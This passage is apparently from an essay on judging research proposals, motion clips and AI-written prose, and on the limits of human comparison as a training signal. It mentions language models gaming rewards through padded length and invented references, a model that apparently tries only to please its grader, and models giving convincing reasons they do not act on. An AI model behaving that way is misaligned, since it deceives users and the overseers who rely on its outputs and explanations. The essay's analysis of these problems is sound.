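A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that this was too little to form a considered opinion. The arithmetic is right, and the objection seems fair. People can judge a two-second walk in a few seconds because everything relevant is on the screen, but the value of a research proposal depends on things that aren't on the page. Quick judgments of proposals may therefore measure little more than how promising they sound.

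### Writing that only looks right

A simulated character can't hover, no matter how much reward hovering would earn, because its movements must follow the simulator's physics. This rules out many bad movements before a judge or discriminator evaluates them. A language model has no comparable constraint. It can invent a reference as easily as it can cite a real one, and it can produce 1,300 tokens as easily as 300 if the reward favours the longer response. In this respect it resembles the motion generators that produced natural-looking but physically impossible movements. Researchers could test those movements with a simulated body, and they can run code or check a mathematical proof, but they have no such test for most prose.

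The analogy with movement is weakest for conduct, such as being honest with users. A walk in a film that looks natural from every angle meets the standard, however the controller produced it. But an honest answer may come from a model that is only trying to please its grader, as the late version of o3 seemed to be, and neither written examples nor comparisons can rule this out.

People care about origins in literature as well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion to the study of literary style, describes interviews with expert readers who learned that they had preferred AI writing. Many responded by valuing writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the text. A blind comparison can't measure that value because it hides the text's origin.

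Text has one advantage over motion clips because it can include reasons. A written example can include an explanation of why the honest answer is right, and a judge can explain a choice, as the readers of the literary passages had to do in two or three sentences. These reasons may help a model learn which features of an example matter. But because reasons are also text, a model can learn to produce convincing ones without acting on them.
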